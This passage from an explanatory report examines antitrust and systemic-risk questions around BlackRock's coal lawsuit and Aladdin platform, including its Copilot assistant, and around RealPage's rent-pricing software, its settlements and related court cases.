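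Real funds would lose less than that, because power companies can pass some of the cost on to households. The funds also own coal's competitors. Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock Investor Sues Board Over Coal Antitrust Claims* reports that a shareholder has sued BlackRock's board, claiming that the company pressured coal producers while profiting from its holdings in natural gas and renewable energy.

The states also respond that the firms were pursuing climate goals rather than profit. If so, it hardly matters whether the plan would have been profitable. But the common ownership hypothesis is about profit, so even a complete victory for the states would be weak evidence that shared shareholders raise air fares, since nobody alleges a climate motive for airlines.

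The firms also argue that disclosure does not control output. A company can publish a detailed report on climate risk and go on mining as much coal as before. At a hearing in June 2025, Kernodle wondered whether pressure for fuller climate disclosures was enough to sustain the lawsuit, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. Investors also have an ordinary reason to ask for production plans, which they need to value a company whose market is shrinking.

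Production plans, however, are more sensitive than emissions data, because a producer that knows its rivals intend to mine less can cut its own output with less fear of losing customers to them. This part of the complaint comes closest to alleging an exchange of competitively sensitive information, and it would be serious if the states could show that the firms wanted the figures for that purpose.

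BlackRock says output fell because power stations have needed less coal for years. Falling demand alone should lower prices as well as output, but the states say prices rose. Restricting supply would reduce output and raise prices, but so would a long decline that closed mines, followed by a sudden recovery in demand. Natural gas did become much more expensive in 2021 and 2022, which made coal more attractive to power companies. The states will have to separate the shareholders' effect from that of the gas market. They will also have to explain why privately held coal producers, in which these shareholders had no votes, did not expand to make up the lost output.

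BlackRock also argues that forcing asset managers to sell their coal shares would make it harder for coal producers to raise money. A forced sale by several of the largest holders would probably push share prices down, at least for a time, and a company with a lower share price has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. This is an argument against only one remedy, and a court could instead restrict how the asset managers use their shares.

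### Vanguard's settlement

Vanguard accepted restrictions of that kind in February 2026. It agreed to pay $29.5 million, expressly denied that it had done anything unlawful, and gave what the settlement calls "Passivity Commitments" for five years. In return the states dropped their claims against it for good. The Climate Litigation Database summarises the main commitments, which cover Vanguard's US funds:

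- Vanguard will vote and talk to companies solely to further the financial interests of each fund's investors.
- It will not urge any company to take a particular step to reduce carbon emissions.
- It will not sell shares, or threaten to, as a way of making a company act.
- It will leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network that the United Nations supports, and stay out of organisations that set output or emissions targets.
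- It will make reasonable efforts to offer investors in its funds a choice over how their shares vote.

The ban on threats to sell is notable because critics of the 2018 airline study argued that such threats give influence even to shareholders who cannot vote. The first commitment is weaker than it seems, because softer competition between two companies may serve the financial interests of a fund that owns shares in both. The settlement deals thoroughly with climate campaigning but does not change the incentive behind the common ownership hypothesis.

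Farah reports that Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general who led the case, called the deal one of the most significant actions against market manipulation of this kind, and that Vanguard said the deal reaffirmed its existing practices. ESG Dive quotes Vanguard as saying that settling would "put this distraction behind us". Companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones, so the payment is poor evidence of what Vanguard did.

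### BlackRock and State Street fight on

The two remaining firms filed new answers to the states' claims in March 2026, then asked Kernodle to throw out, without a trial, the claim for damages on behalf of people who never bought coal but paid for electricity generated from it. US Supreme Court precedent generally bars indirect buyers like these from recovering damages under federal antitrust law. The states replied in April that only Iowa and Nebraska want damages for indirect buyers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026).

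BlackRock and State Street responded on 4 May that the path from their investments to household electricity bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets", according to MLex's *BlackRock, State Street file reply for judgment against US states' antitrust claims* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on their request for judgment since. Granting it would reduce the money at stake but would not end the lawsuit. In a securities filing, BlackRock says it does not expect its lawsuits and regulatory matters, taken together, to have a material effect on the company.

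The change of attorney general in Texas may affect the case more than the motion does. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, takes over from Paxton in January 2027 and intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits, according to *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026). Johnson campaigned against the politicisation of the office but named antitrust enforcement as one of the functions he wanted it to focus on, according to *Texas Republicans built the attorney general's office into a conservative machine* (2026), a Texas Tribune article in The Gilmer Mirror. It is uncertain whether Texas will stay in the case, but the other states are also plaintiffs and could continue without it.

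### What a shared owner can do with its view

The complaint is mostly about the influence an investor gains by owning shares in competing coal producers. A producer that cuts output alone loses customers to its rivals, but all of them can gain if they cut back together, as in the two-firm example. An investor with shares in two rivals can ask both to cut output and tell each that it has asked the other. A producer would have to talk to its competitors to do the same, which would risk a separate antitrust case. No one has proven that any of the three asset managers coordinated producers in this way.

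The case includes less about what the owners knew. Votes and pledges were public, as are production plans once a company publishes them. The states may still find private records of meetings with producers, since Vanguard agreed to hand over some evidence and the other two firms are still in the case. Vanguard's commitments restrict what it may ask of companies and which groups it may join, but its staff can still meet the managers of competing producers.

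## Aladdin, BlackRock's portfolio system used by other investors

BlackRock can influence companies as a shareholder, and it also runs software that holds records of other investors' portfolios. The software, Aladdin, began in 1988 as BlackRock's own ledger of bonds, and BlackRock has sold it as a product since 2000. *BlackRock's black box* (Henderson and Walker, 2020) reports that its users include pension funds, insurers and rival asset managers, among them Vanguard and State Street. Apple, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, use it to manage their spare cash. The firms BlackRock observes through Aladdin therefore include its closest competitors.

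### What Aladdin does for a client

When an insurer that uses Aladdin wants to buy $50 million of an airline's bonds, Aladdin already has a record of everything the insurer owns. The insurer's fund managers, compliance staff and accountants all use this record. Many fund houses used to keep this information in hundreds of separate systems, according to DPN's 2017 article *BlackRock bets on Aladdin as genie of growth*.

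The software then estimates how the purchase would change the insurer's risk. It generates many possible futures from historical data, calculates the portfolio's value in each, and shows how much the insurer could lose on a bad day. It can also simulate a particular event, such as a pandemic or the failure of a large bank.

Aladdin then checks the purchase against the rules. The law may limit how much an insurer can hold in risky bonds, and the insurer may have its own limit of, say, 3 per cent in any one company. If the purchase is within the limits, the fund manager can send the order to a dealer or a trading system, and Aladdin updates the record once the trade is complete. In 2017 Aladdin handled 250,000 trades a day. BlackRock continues to add routes to the market, such as a connection to Adroit Trading Technologies' trading software, which BlackRock (2026) announced in September.

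Aladdin can hold a client's investments, its planned trades, and the limits that would force the client to sell, all of which are competitively sensitive.

Clients can't easily leave Aladdin, because moving on or off it can take years. One client that spent three years moving onto it told Henderson and Walker that the move was like "changing a tyre while speeding round a racetrack". In January 2020 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned that the failure of a large portfolio and risk system could seriously harm consumers. The EU has since created a regime for supervising critical technology suppliers to financial firms.

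### How much money is on the platform

BlackRock's latest figure is $25 trillion, from a December 2025 Q&A about hosting Aladdin on Amazon's cloud, published in Zawya's *BlackRock partners with AWS to deliver Aladdin on secure scalable cloud infrastructure*.

That is different from the money BlackRock itself manages, which was $14.0 trillion at the end of the same month, according to BlackRock's annual report. By the end of September 2026, it had grown to $15.49 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *BlackRock profit jumps as resilient markets lift fees* (2026).

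BlackRock is Aladdin's biggest user, but it did not say whether the $25 trillion includes its own funds. Other investors account for about $11 trillion if the figure includes all of BlackRock's funds, and the total on the platform is about $39 trillion if it includes none of them.

Henderson and Walker counted $21.6 trillion in early 2020 from only a third of Aladdin's 240 clients. Share prices have risen a great deal since, so a total of $25 trillion for all clients almost six years later is surprisingly low. Perhaps the journalists counted everything those clients owned, while BlackRock counts only what they manage on Aladdin. The same bonds could also be counted twice if a pension fund and the asset manager it employs both use the platform.

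### The AI layer

Aladdin's risk models are statistical software that predates language models. BlackRock has added an assistant, Aladdin Copilot, to all of the platform's roughly 100 applications. Two BlackRock engineers, Valdez and Rosales, explained how it works in a 2025 conference talk, *LangChain Interrupt 2025 Aladdin Copilot*.

In one example, a user asks how much of a portfolio is exposed to aerospace companies. Copilot receives the question along with information about the application the user has open, the portfolios and assets on the screen, and the user's settings. A first filter looks for abusive or irrelevant requests and for personal data.

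Copilot then has to find the right tool. Between 50 and 60 engineering teams, each responsible for an area such as trading, register their software in a shared catalogue. A team can register a tool, which performs one existing Aladdin function, or a specialised agent, which handles a more complicated task. The catalogue has a couple of thousand entries, too many for a language model to choose among reliably, so a second filter reduces them to 20 or 30. The filter also removes any entries that the user or the application isn't permitted to use.

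A supervisor model now plans the work, calls a tool or an agent, and uses the result to choose the next step. It repeats this until it has an answer or stops without one. A final check screens the reply for invented facts before the user sees it. In the example, the reply was 5 per cent. In 2025 the supervisor was GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The engineers chose a single supervisor over agents that communicate freely with each other because it was easier to build and test.

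Copilot's instructions forbid it to give investment advice. To test that rule, the engineers work with specialists to define what counts as advice, write many artificial questions and have other language models judge the answers. These tests run every day and whenever someone changes the code. The engineers did not describe any test of whether one client's data could reach another.

*BlackRock Aladdin prioritizing semantic layer for agentic AI* (Natale, 2026) reports that BlackRock is working on a semantic layer before it uses AI for more tasks. A semantic layer gives each term a fixed meaning across a company's data. Without it, one AI agent asked about exposure to an airline might count only the airline's shares, while another might also count its bonds and aircraft leases.

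### What is known about the firewalls

Within one client's account, Copilot can use what is on the user's screen and whatever the permitted tools can retrieve. For a senior fund manager, that could include holdings, cash, risk limits and the number of shares the fund may still buy. The permissions described in the talk control who can use each tool, but a firewall between clients has to control whose records a tool can open.

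BlackRock does not appear to have published an explanation of how that firewall works or an outside audit of it, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own account. It is also unclear which BlackRock employees can open a client's portfolio, whether the company's own fund managers receive any statistics drawn from clients' holdings, and whether anyone keeps and reads the questions that clients put to Copilot. Clients may learn more from their contracts and from confidential audits, so the lack of public information is not evidence that the firewall is weak.

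BlackRock publicly discloses some pooling of data. Its eFront software for private investments, such as buyout funds, includes performance benchmarks that BlackRock calculates from the cash flows of 9,300 funds. Such a benchmark need not reveal what any one fund did, and investors find it useful because private funds publish so little. But BlackRock does not explain in its short description where the cash-flow data come from or what the funds agreed to.

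### Does BlackRock have an information advantage?

Advance knowledge of a large trade is worth money. If a client is about to sell $2 billion of a bond and the sale will lower the price by 0.4 per cent, a trader who knows this can sell $500 million of the same bond first and avoid a $2 million loss. Knowing the limits at which several clients must sell would be even more valuable, because the trader could see where a small fall in price could turn into a large one.

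No court or regulator appears to have found that BlackRock used Aladdin clients' data for its own trading, and Henderson and Walker reported no such case in their long critical investigation. But they found commercial ties that give clients reason to be careful. BlackRock offered discounts to institutions that invested in its funds and signed up to Aladdin. Rivals suspected that BlackRock's shareholdings had helped persuade companies such as the bank Santander to choose Aladdin, but BlackRock denied this.

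BlackRock has good reasons to keep client data away from its traders. Its technology business, which is mostly Aladdin, earned $974 million in 2019, and many clients would leave if they caught the company trading on their secrets. Much of the money BlackRock itself manages is in index funds, where such secrets are of little use. These reasons are weaker for an individual employee on the active side of the business, who could profit from a leak without sharing the company's losses.

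It is somewhat reassuring that BlackRock's competitors use Aladdin, since they have lawyers, technical staff and a lot to lose. But Amundi, Europe's largest asset manager, moved Pioneer off Aladdin and onto its own software after buying the Italian fund company. "I don't want to be dependent on a competitor," Amundi's chief executive, Yves Perrier, told Henderson and Walker.

A 2013 scandal at Bloomberg shows how a firewall can have a gap that clients don't know about. Bloomberg sells terminals that banks and investors use for prices, news and messages, and also employs journalists. One of its reporters asked Goldman Sachs whether a partner had left the bank, and mentioned that he hadn't logged in to his terminal for some time. Goldman complained, and it emerged that Bloomberg's reporters could look up when a subscriber had last logged in, which broad types of function they used, and what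 they had asked the help desk. The reporters could not see trades, portfolios or private messages. Bloomberg ended the access, and its editor-in-chief, Matthew Winkler, apologised and called the error inexcusable.

Reporters had this access from the early days of Bloomberg's news service, and it came to light only because one of them mentioned it to a client. The company had protected the data that seemed most secret, but records of how people used the terminal were also revealing.

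Aladdin's Copilot makes usage records more revealing than they were in 2013. A login time shows only that someone was at work, whereas a question about how quickly a fund could sell its airline bonds suggests what the fund may do next. A firewall that covers holdings but not questions would leave this information unprotected. There is no evidence that BlackRock's fund managers can see such questions, but BlackRock could easily state publicly that they can't.

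### Would Aladdin's users all sell at once?

Another worry is that investors who use Aladdin could behave alike. In January 2020 the pension fund for Los Angeles County's employees gave the risk of "groupthink" as one reason for declining Aladdin's risk tools. Critics quoted in Financial Advisor's *BlackRock Woos Wealth Managers With Risk X-Ray Tool*, some of whom sell competing software, also argue that hundreds of clients using one system could share its blind spots.

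In a hypothetical example, ten funds each hold $10 billion of the same bonds, and each has a rule that a bad day must not cost it more than $200 million. Their risk model estimates a bad day's loss at 2 per cent, so every fund is exactly at its limit. The estimate then rises, mistakenly, to 2.5 per cent. Each fund can now hold only $8 billion (200 million divided by 0.025), so it has to sell $2 billion. The example assumes that the price falls by 1 per cent for every $5 billion of net sales.

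| Situation | Net sales | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| All ten funds use the faulty model | $20 billion | 4% |
| Only one fund uses it | $2 billion | 0.4% |
| All ten use it, but five hold only $7 billion each and buy up to their limit | $5 billion | 1% |

When all ten funds sell, the price falls and each fund loses $320 million on the bonds it keeps, more than the loss the rule was meant to prevent. The lower price may also set off more selling. Each fund's remaining bonds are now worth $7.68 billion. If the fall raises the model's estimate to 3 per cent, the limit drops to about $6.7 billion and each fund has to sell another $1 billion, which lowers the price by a further 2 per cent.

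BlackRock replies that clients make their own decisions. Jody Kochansky, who then ran the Aladdin product group, said in 2017 that every client has its own risk department, which examines the model and "overlays its own views". Rob Goldstein, BlackRock's chief operating officer, told Henderson and Walker that the risk tools support portfolio managers and do not replace them. Under BlackRock's legal terms, users are solely responsible for their investment decisions, and Aladdin's output is not investment advice.

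The last row of the table shows why this is a serious answer. All ten funds use the same faulty model, yet the price falls by only 1 per cent because half of them have room to buy. The answer therefore depends on how much clients' limits and judgements differ. They probably differ a good deal in ordinary times, since an insurer, a pension fund and Apple's treasury want different things from their investments. They may differ less in a crisis, because regulators, trustees and clients all press managers to reduce risk at the same moment, and a manager who overrides the model and loses money will find that decision hard to defend.

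Goldstein also pointed to competing platforms. In 2017 the Danish company SimCorp said its rival system, Dimension, had about $20 trillion in assets on it, roughly as much as Aladdin had then. An undated trade column, WatersTechnology's *BlackRock's Aladdin*, accepts that a shared platform could be dangerous if its design encouraged groupthink, but argues that a platform's size alone does not show that it encourages groupthink. That is right, but competing platforms reduce the danger less if they learn from the same market history and so make the same mistakes.

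AI tools could weaken BlackRock's reply if clients also begin to use the same assistant to interpret the risk figures. One existing product, Auto Commentary, partly avoids this problem. It drafts portfolio explanations for financial advisers, and Morgan Stanley was the first to adopt it. According to BlackRock's *Aladdin Wealth™ Launches AI-Enabled Commentary Tool for Wealth Advisors* (2025), the tool combines Aladdin's risk analysis with the market views of the adviser's firm and the customer's holdings and preferences. Two firms with different views should therefore get different explanations, though thousands of advisers at one firm may give their customers much the same message.

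Financial regulators have begun to worry about shared AI models in general. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that firms relying on a small number of AI models could take similar positions and worsen a crisis by reacting alike. In December 2025 scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, its EU counterpart, listed the uniformity of models among the features of AI that could increase systemic risk, along with its speed and people's excessive trust in it. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed around AI. None of these warnings rests on a measured case of investors selling together because they shared an AI model.

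Correlated behaviour among Aladdin's users would be difficult to measure. Eschenbaum could test for it among Australian batteries because the bids were public and he could find out which software most of the batteries used. Investors' trades are mostly confidential, and no public register shows which funds rely on Aladdin's risk models or how closely they follow them. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the use of AI in finance and lacked comparable data.

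## RealPage and the pricing of apartment rents

RealPage, a software company in Texas, collects confidential lease records from competing landlords and recommends the rent each of them should charge, whereas BlackRock's clients use Aladdin to judge risks and then decide for themselves what to trade. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage, alleging that its software helped landlords avoid competing. In January 2025 they added six large property companies as defendants. RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Nine states are still suing it, and no court has yet held a trial on whether the software was illegal.

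### How the software arrives at a rent

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement to the court, gives the fullest public description of the software. It is one side's account, but RealPage accepted many of the same definitions in the settlement, so there is little reason to doubt the basic steps it describes.

RealPage sells three pricing products. Two of them, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, take their data directly from the software landlords use to record leases and payments. The records cover rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that advocates antitrust enforcement, the records update every night and include the rent tenants pay after discounts, whereas a competitor reading advertisements would see only the asking rent.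 The third product, Lease Rent Options, uses figures that the landlord types in.

AIRM then runs three models. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment. The other two predict how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal offer and the other after. RealPage trains all three models on past records from many landlords. They are an older kind of machine-learning model, not language models.

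For each floor plan (a group of similar apartments in one building), the software also sets a range from the lowest to the highest rent at rival properties and estimates how demand would respond to a change in rent. If a building is too new to have a history, the software uses data from another building.

The software uses all this to produce a recommended rent for each floor plan and a price for each apartment. Pinnacle, one of the landlords in the case, reviewed the floor-plan recommendations daily, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle's settlement. A landlord can reject a recommendation or switch on "auto-accept", which puts a recommended rent into effect without review if it falls within certain limits.

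### The features in dispute

The government alleges that several features of RealPage's software push rents up. The most important is what it calls a hard floor and a soft ceiling. Suppose similar apartments nearby rent for between $1,400 and $1,800, and the model calculates that a landlord with many empty apartments would do best at $1,300. The software would allegedly recommend no less than $1,400. If demand were strong and the best rent were $1,900, it could recommend that amount. Where most nearby buildings also use RealPage, the floor may be slow to fall, because each building's floor depends on the others' rents.

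Another feature raises the recommended rent once a floor plan reaches its target occupancy. Lowering the target number of leases has a similar effect because it makes apartments appear scarcer than they are. The government also alleges that RealPage made its recommendations tedious to reject and urged landlords to turn on auto-accept.

Some of the alleged coordination took place between people. RealPage held meetings for its users, where competing landlords allegedly discussed pricing strategies and market trends using non-public data. According to the government, both RealPage and landlords used the phrase "a rising tide" to describe how the software would move rents together.

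Prosecutors said that one landlord told RealPage it started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 per cent within 11 months. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation led dozens of tenants to sue, reported the figure. The increase is weak evidence of the software's effect without a comparison with similar buildings over the same months.

### Estimates of the harm

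In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim worked out which property managers had adopted pricing software and when, then matched this to rents and occupancy at US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Rents at buildings with the software rose more than at neighbouring buildings when demand was strong and fell more when it was weak, as one would expect from a better forecasting tool. But rents were higher where more landlords used the software, including at buildings that did not use it.

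To test whether coordination could explain this, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how readily renters switch between buildings. They then calculated the markup each building's landlord would choose independently and the markup it would choose if all the software's users were maximising their combined profit. Subtracting a markup from the actual rent leaves an implied cost. A landlord's costs should be unrelated to the competition it faces, so if the implied costs vary with that competition, the assumption behind the markup is probably wrong. Independent pricing did worse on this test than coordination. They put the extra markup at about $25 a month on each of 4.2 million apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year.

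The test only compares how well two models fit the data, and both could be wrong. Landlords also chose when to adopt the software, and they may have adopted it in cities where rents were about to rise anyway. The data end before the steep rent increases of 2021 and 2022.

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, published by the White House Council of Economic Advisers in December 2024, gave a larger figure. It estimated that renters in apartments priced by such software overpaid by an average of $70 a month in 2023, or $3.8 billion in total, which implies about 4.5 million apartments. The Council assumed that landlords using the software coordinated their prices, rather than testing for it again, and calculated how much this would raise rents in each metropolitan area. The Council was part of an administration that was suing RealPage at the time.

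### RealPage's reply

RealPage's first answer is that landlords are free to reject its recommendations. They are, but they can also follow a recommendation partway. The American Antitrust Institute gives the example of software that recommends a 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord expects its rivals to have received similar advice, so each feels safe raising rents by 10 per cent. Rents then rise across the market even though no landlord accepted the recommendation. The gap between the recommended and the final rent is therefore a better measure of the software's influence than the acceptance rate.

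Stephen Weissman, a lawyer for RealPage, told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects". Vacancies are useful evidence because landlords who coordinate to raise rents should end up with more empty apartments. A landlord with 100 apartments earns more by letting 94 of them at $1,560 than 97 at $1,500. The landlord might make that choice without coordinating, so extra vacancies would not prove the government's case, but a lasting fall in vacancies with no fall in rents would be hard to reconcile with it. Calder-Wang and Kim's results partly support RealPage, since the software's users cut rents faster in weak markets. But they also found that rents rose with the software's share of the market, which does not fit the claim of lower rents overall.

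RealPage also blames high rents on a shortage of housing, which probably explains most of the rise in rents in many American cities. But $25 or even $70 a month is a small part of a typical rent, so the software could have added that much while the shortage caused the rest of the increase. The shortage also makes coordination more profitable, because tenants have fewer other apartments to choose from.

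### When a shared vendor raises prices

A pricing vendor that serves rivals can change what customers pay even if nobody colludes. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), Harrington modelled a vendor that wants only to sell as much software as it can. He found that such a vendor makes prices follow demand more closely, which costs customers money even though the average price does not rise.

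Two landlords in one town can illustrate the result. The number of apartments each lets is

a − 2 × (its own rent) + (its rival's rent)

where a is 3,600 in a weak month and 5,400 in a strong one, and the two kinds of month are equally common. Letting an apartment costs the landlord nothing extra.

| How the landlords set rents | Weak month | Strong month | Average rent per let apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
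| Neither can forecast demand | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Each forecasts demand for itself | $1,200 | $1,800 | $1,560 |
| Both use a vendor that maximises its own fees | $1,050 | $1,950 | $1,568 |
| Both use a vendor that maximises their joint profit | $1,800 | $2,700 | $2,340 |

The third row is Harrington's case. The vendor can charge a landlord at most the difference between what the landlord earns with the software and what it would earn without it. If the vendor raised every recommendation by $100, a landlord without the software would gain too, because it could undercut a rival whose rent had gone up. Raising the average rent therefore doesn't let the vendor charge more. Making rents vary more with demand does, because a landlord that cannot forecast demand cannot copy the variation. Rents still average $1,500 over the two months, but tenants pay more overall because more of them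 rent in the strong month, when rents are higher. Most of that $68 increase comes from forecasting, which landlords could do without sharing a vendor, and only $8 comes from the vendor's design.

The vendor needs a different objective to get from the third row to the fourth. Landlords might agree to follow recommendations that maximise their combined profit, or the vendor might earn a share of that profit. The vendor also needs a way to stop landlords from undercutting the recommended rents. If one landlord charges $2,250, the average of the two joint-profit rents, the other would make the most profit in an average month by charging about $1,690. Pooled data make undercutting much easier to prevent because the vendor can see who has done it.

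Pooled data also improve forecasts, so proof that a vendor pooled its clients' data doesn't show which row of the table describes the vendor. A clearer sign is whether average rents rise as more landlords join, because they should not rise if the vendor is only selling better forecasts. Calder-Wang and Kim found that they did rise. Their $25 estimate is far below the $772 gap between the last two rows, but the example has only two landlords, and RealPage's clients compete with many buildings that do not use its software. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV.

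### The federal settlement

The settlement, set out in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), has separate rules for running RealPage's software and for training its models.

When the software recommends a rent, it may use the landlord's own records and public information, but not RealPage's confidential data about other owners' buildings, with two exceptions. For a building with less than two years of history, it may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area if the landlord has no comparable building. RealPage may also keep using some survey data it collected before the end of September 2024.

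Training is less restricted, and RealPage may still train its models on confidential data from competing landlords if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. Twelve months is the most common length of a US lease, so most of these records describe rents that tenants no longer pay. RealPage may train only one model on the rents themselves, the one that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. The three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and any new model trained on such data must not distinguish between places at all. The Justice Department reasons that landlords compete within cities, so a model that distinguishes only between states cannot learn how to coordinate a local market.

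RealPage must change several of the disputed features. A landlord that lets recommendations rise 5 per cent above the top of the range must also be able to let them fall 5 per cent below the bottom. In the earlier example, the software could then recommend anything from $1,330 to $1,890. Landlords must set their own limits for auto-accept, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting recommendations or make refusing them harder. It must also stop surveying landlords for confidential data to use in setting rents and hosting discussions of pricing strategy.

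A monitor chosen by the Justice Department will check compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months, and the department may inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four. RealPage pays no penalty. The company told ProPublica that it had already made or planned the required changes to its software.

### Can public data align rents?

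Critics of the settlement doubt that restricting confidential data will be enough. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing", Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, said in Common Dreams. The American Antitrust Institute argued in its comments to the Justice Department that landlords can coordinate by following the same pricing rule, whatever data go into it. RealPage may also add detailed public information on local rents and vacancies, from sources such as the property website Zillow, to the older data from its clients.

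This objection is sound in theory. The vendor in the table that maximises joint profit needs a common rule and a good forecast of demand, which public data might provide. Without confidential data, it loses much of its ability to catch cheats, because advertised rents leave out private discounts. The new rules should therefore make coordination harder to sustain, but not impossible. Less information also doesn't always help customers, as Australia showed when petrol margins rose after Coles left Informed Sources.

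The Institute also identifies a possible loophole for information about competitors that a landlord gathers and enters into the software itself. It says RealPage may use this information both to recommend rents and to train its models. The claim about training appears to be wrong, because the judgment bars RealPage from training on such data. The judgment also forbids RealPage to pass one landlord's entries to another. But a landlord that learned of a rival's plans could apparently still enter them to improve its own recommendations. The exchange between the two landlords might be illegal, but the government would have to find out about it before it could act.

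The Institute is also concerned about the definition of "subject property". On one reading, RealPage could keep using the confidential data of all its clients and would have to exclude only data from landlords that don't use its pricing software. The Institute accepts that other parts of the text weigh against this reading. The Justice Department's explanation also weighs against it, because it describes recommendations as based solely on an owner's own data and public data.

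The Justice Department received eight public comments on the settlement and stood by it in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). Yet it has since imposed stricter terms on Pinnacle, which may not use any outside pricing product trained on other landlords' data, however old. Pinnacle therefore could not use models that RealPage may lawfully keep selling to others. Albertson, Ensign and colleagues point out in *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* that New York has gone further, with a law that covers software drawing on several landlords' data even when the data are public.

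### Where the lawsuits stand

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage had 180 days from the start of the interim order to make most of the changes, so landlords have been using the fully revised software for only months, which is too short a time to judge its effect on rents.

Nine of the states that sued alongside the Justice Department did not join its settlement. RealPage argued that the settlement had left these states nothing to sue over, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss their case around the start of October 2026. The states want the court to stop RealPage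 and landlords from sharing non-public information and working together to raise rents.

In June 2026, the same nine states settled with LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, for $7 million. The judge approved the agreement later that month, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). LivCor has stopped using RealPage's software and must help the states with their case against the company, the California Attorney General said. LivCor must accept a monitor if it later uses another company's pricing algorithm that isn't certified as meeting the settlement's terms.

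Greystar, the largest US landlord, also agreed to pay the nine states $7 million, or about $8.50 for each of the more than 820,000 apartments it manages, according to Courthouse News. The states gain more from the landlords' changes in conduct and their help as witnesses than from payments this small.

Renters have recovered more through a class action in Tennessee on behalf of everyone who rented an apartment covered by a RealPage pricing licence between October 2018 and November 2025. A judge gave final approval to settlements of about $360 million in October 2026, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says the court has not decided who is right. The total is less than a tenth of the Council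 of Economic Advisers' estimate of renters' losses in 2023 alone, and a little over a quarter of Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of a year's losses. Settlements depend on both the risks of a trial and the size of the harm, so this comparison cannot show which estimate is closer.

The deal also limits what other governments can recover. The attorneys general of Washington, D.C., Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington state may still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not compensation for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The judge in the D.C. case cancelled its March 2027 jury trial date. *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a judge in New Jersey let most of the state's claims proceed because the state alleges that all but one of the landlords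 had largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage.

### The casino hotels that shared software but not data

Similar claims failed against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued several casino hotels that licensed pricing software from the same company, Cendyn, and argued that the hotels' use of it had raised room rates. A federal judge in Nevada dismissed the case for good in May 2024 because the hotels had begun using the software at different times and could ignore its recommendations, and because the guests had not plausibly alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

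On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired and argued only that the software licences themselves restrained competition. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in August 2025. It held that a hotel does not give up its freedom to compete by buying software to help it set prices, even if its rivals buy the same product.

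RealPage's clients could also reject recommendations, so the main difference is the data. A landlord takes part in an exchange when it sends its actual rents to a shared vendor, knowing that competitors do the same and that the vendor will use the records to advise them all. It would have good reason to withhold its records if the others withheld theirs, which helps plaintiffs argue that the landlords were acting together. A hotel has a reason to buy software that uses only the hotel's own records and public prices, whatever its rivals choose.

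Judges disagree on how to treat such cases. In December 2023, the Tennessee judge let the renters' claims against RealPage proceed, but under a standard that requires plaintiffs to prove harm to competition. A year later, Judge Robert Lasnik in Washington state allowed a case against Yardi, a rival maker of rent-setting software, on the stricter theory that the alleged scheme would be illegal in itself. Bloomberg Law's *Yardi Systems Loses Bid to Toss Algorithm Price-Fixing Suit* (2024) noted that two other courts had ruled differently in similar cases.

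The American Antitrust Institute supported the hotel guests' appeal with much the same argument it made against the RealPage settlement, that a common pricing rule can restrain competition even without shared data. After *Gibson*, plaintiffs in the western states who make that argument will probably need evidence that the software's users agreed to follow the rule or that the vendor restricted their freedom to depart from it.

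## Pricing algorithms in simulations and at German petrol stations

The guests in *Gibson* lost partly because they could not plausibly allege that the hotels' software pooled confidential data. Economists have studied cases with even less sharing, where each firm has its own pricing algorithm and sees only its rivals' posted prices. In simulations, such algorithms have learned to keep prices high without being told to. At German petrol stations, margins rose where all local competitors appear to have adopted pricing software.

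### How Q-learning works

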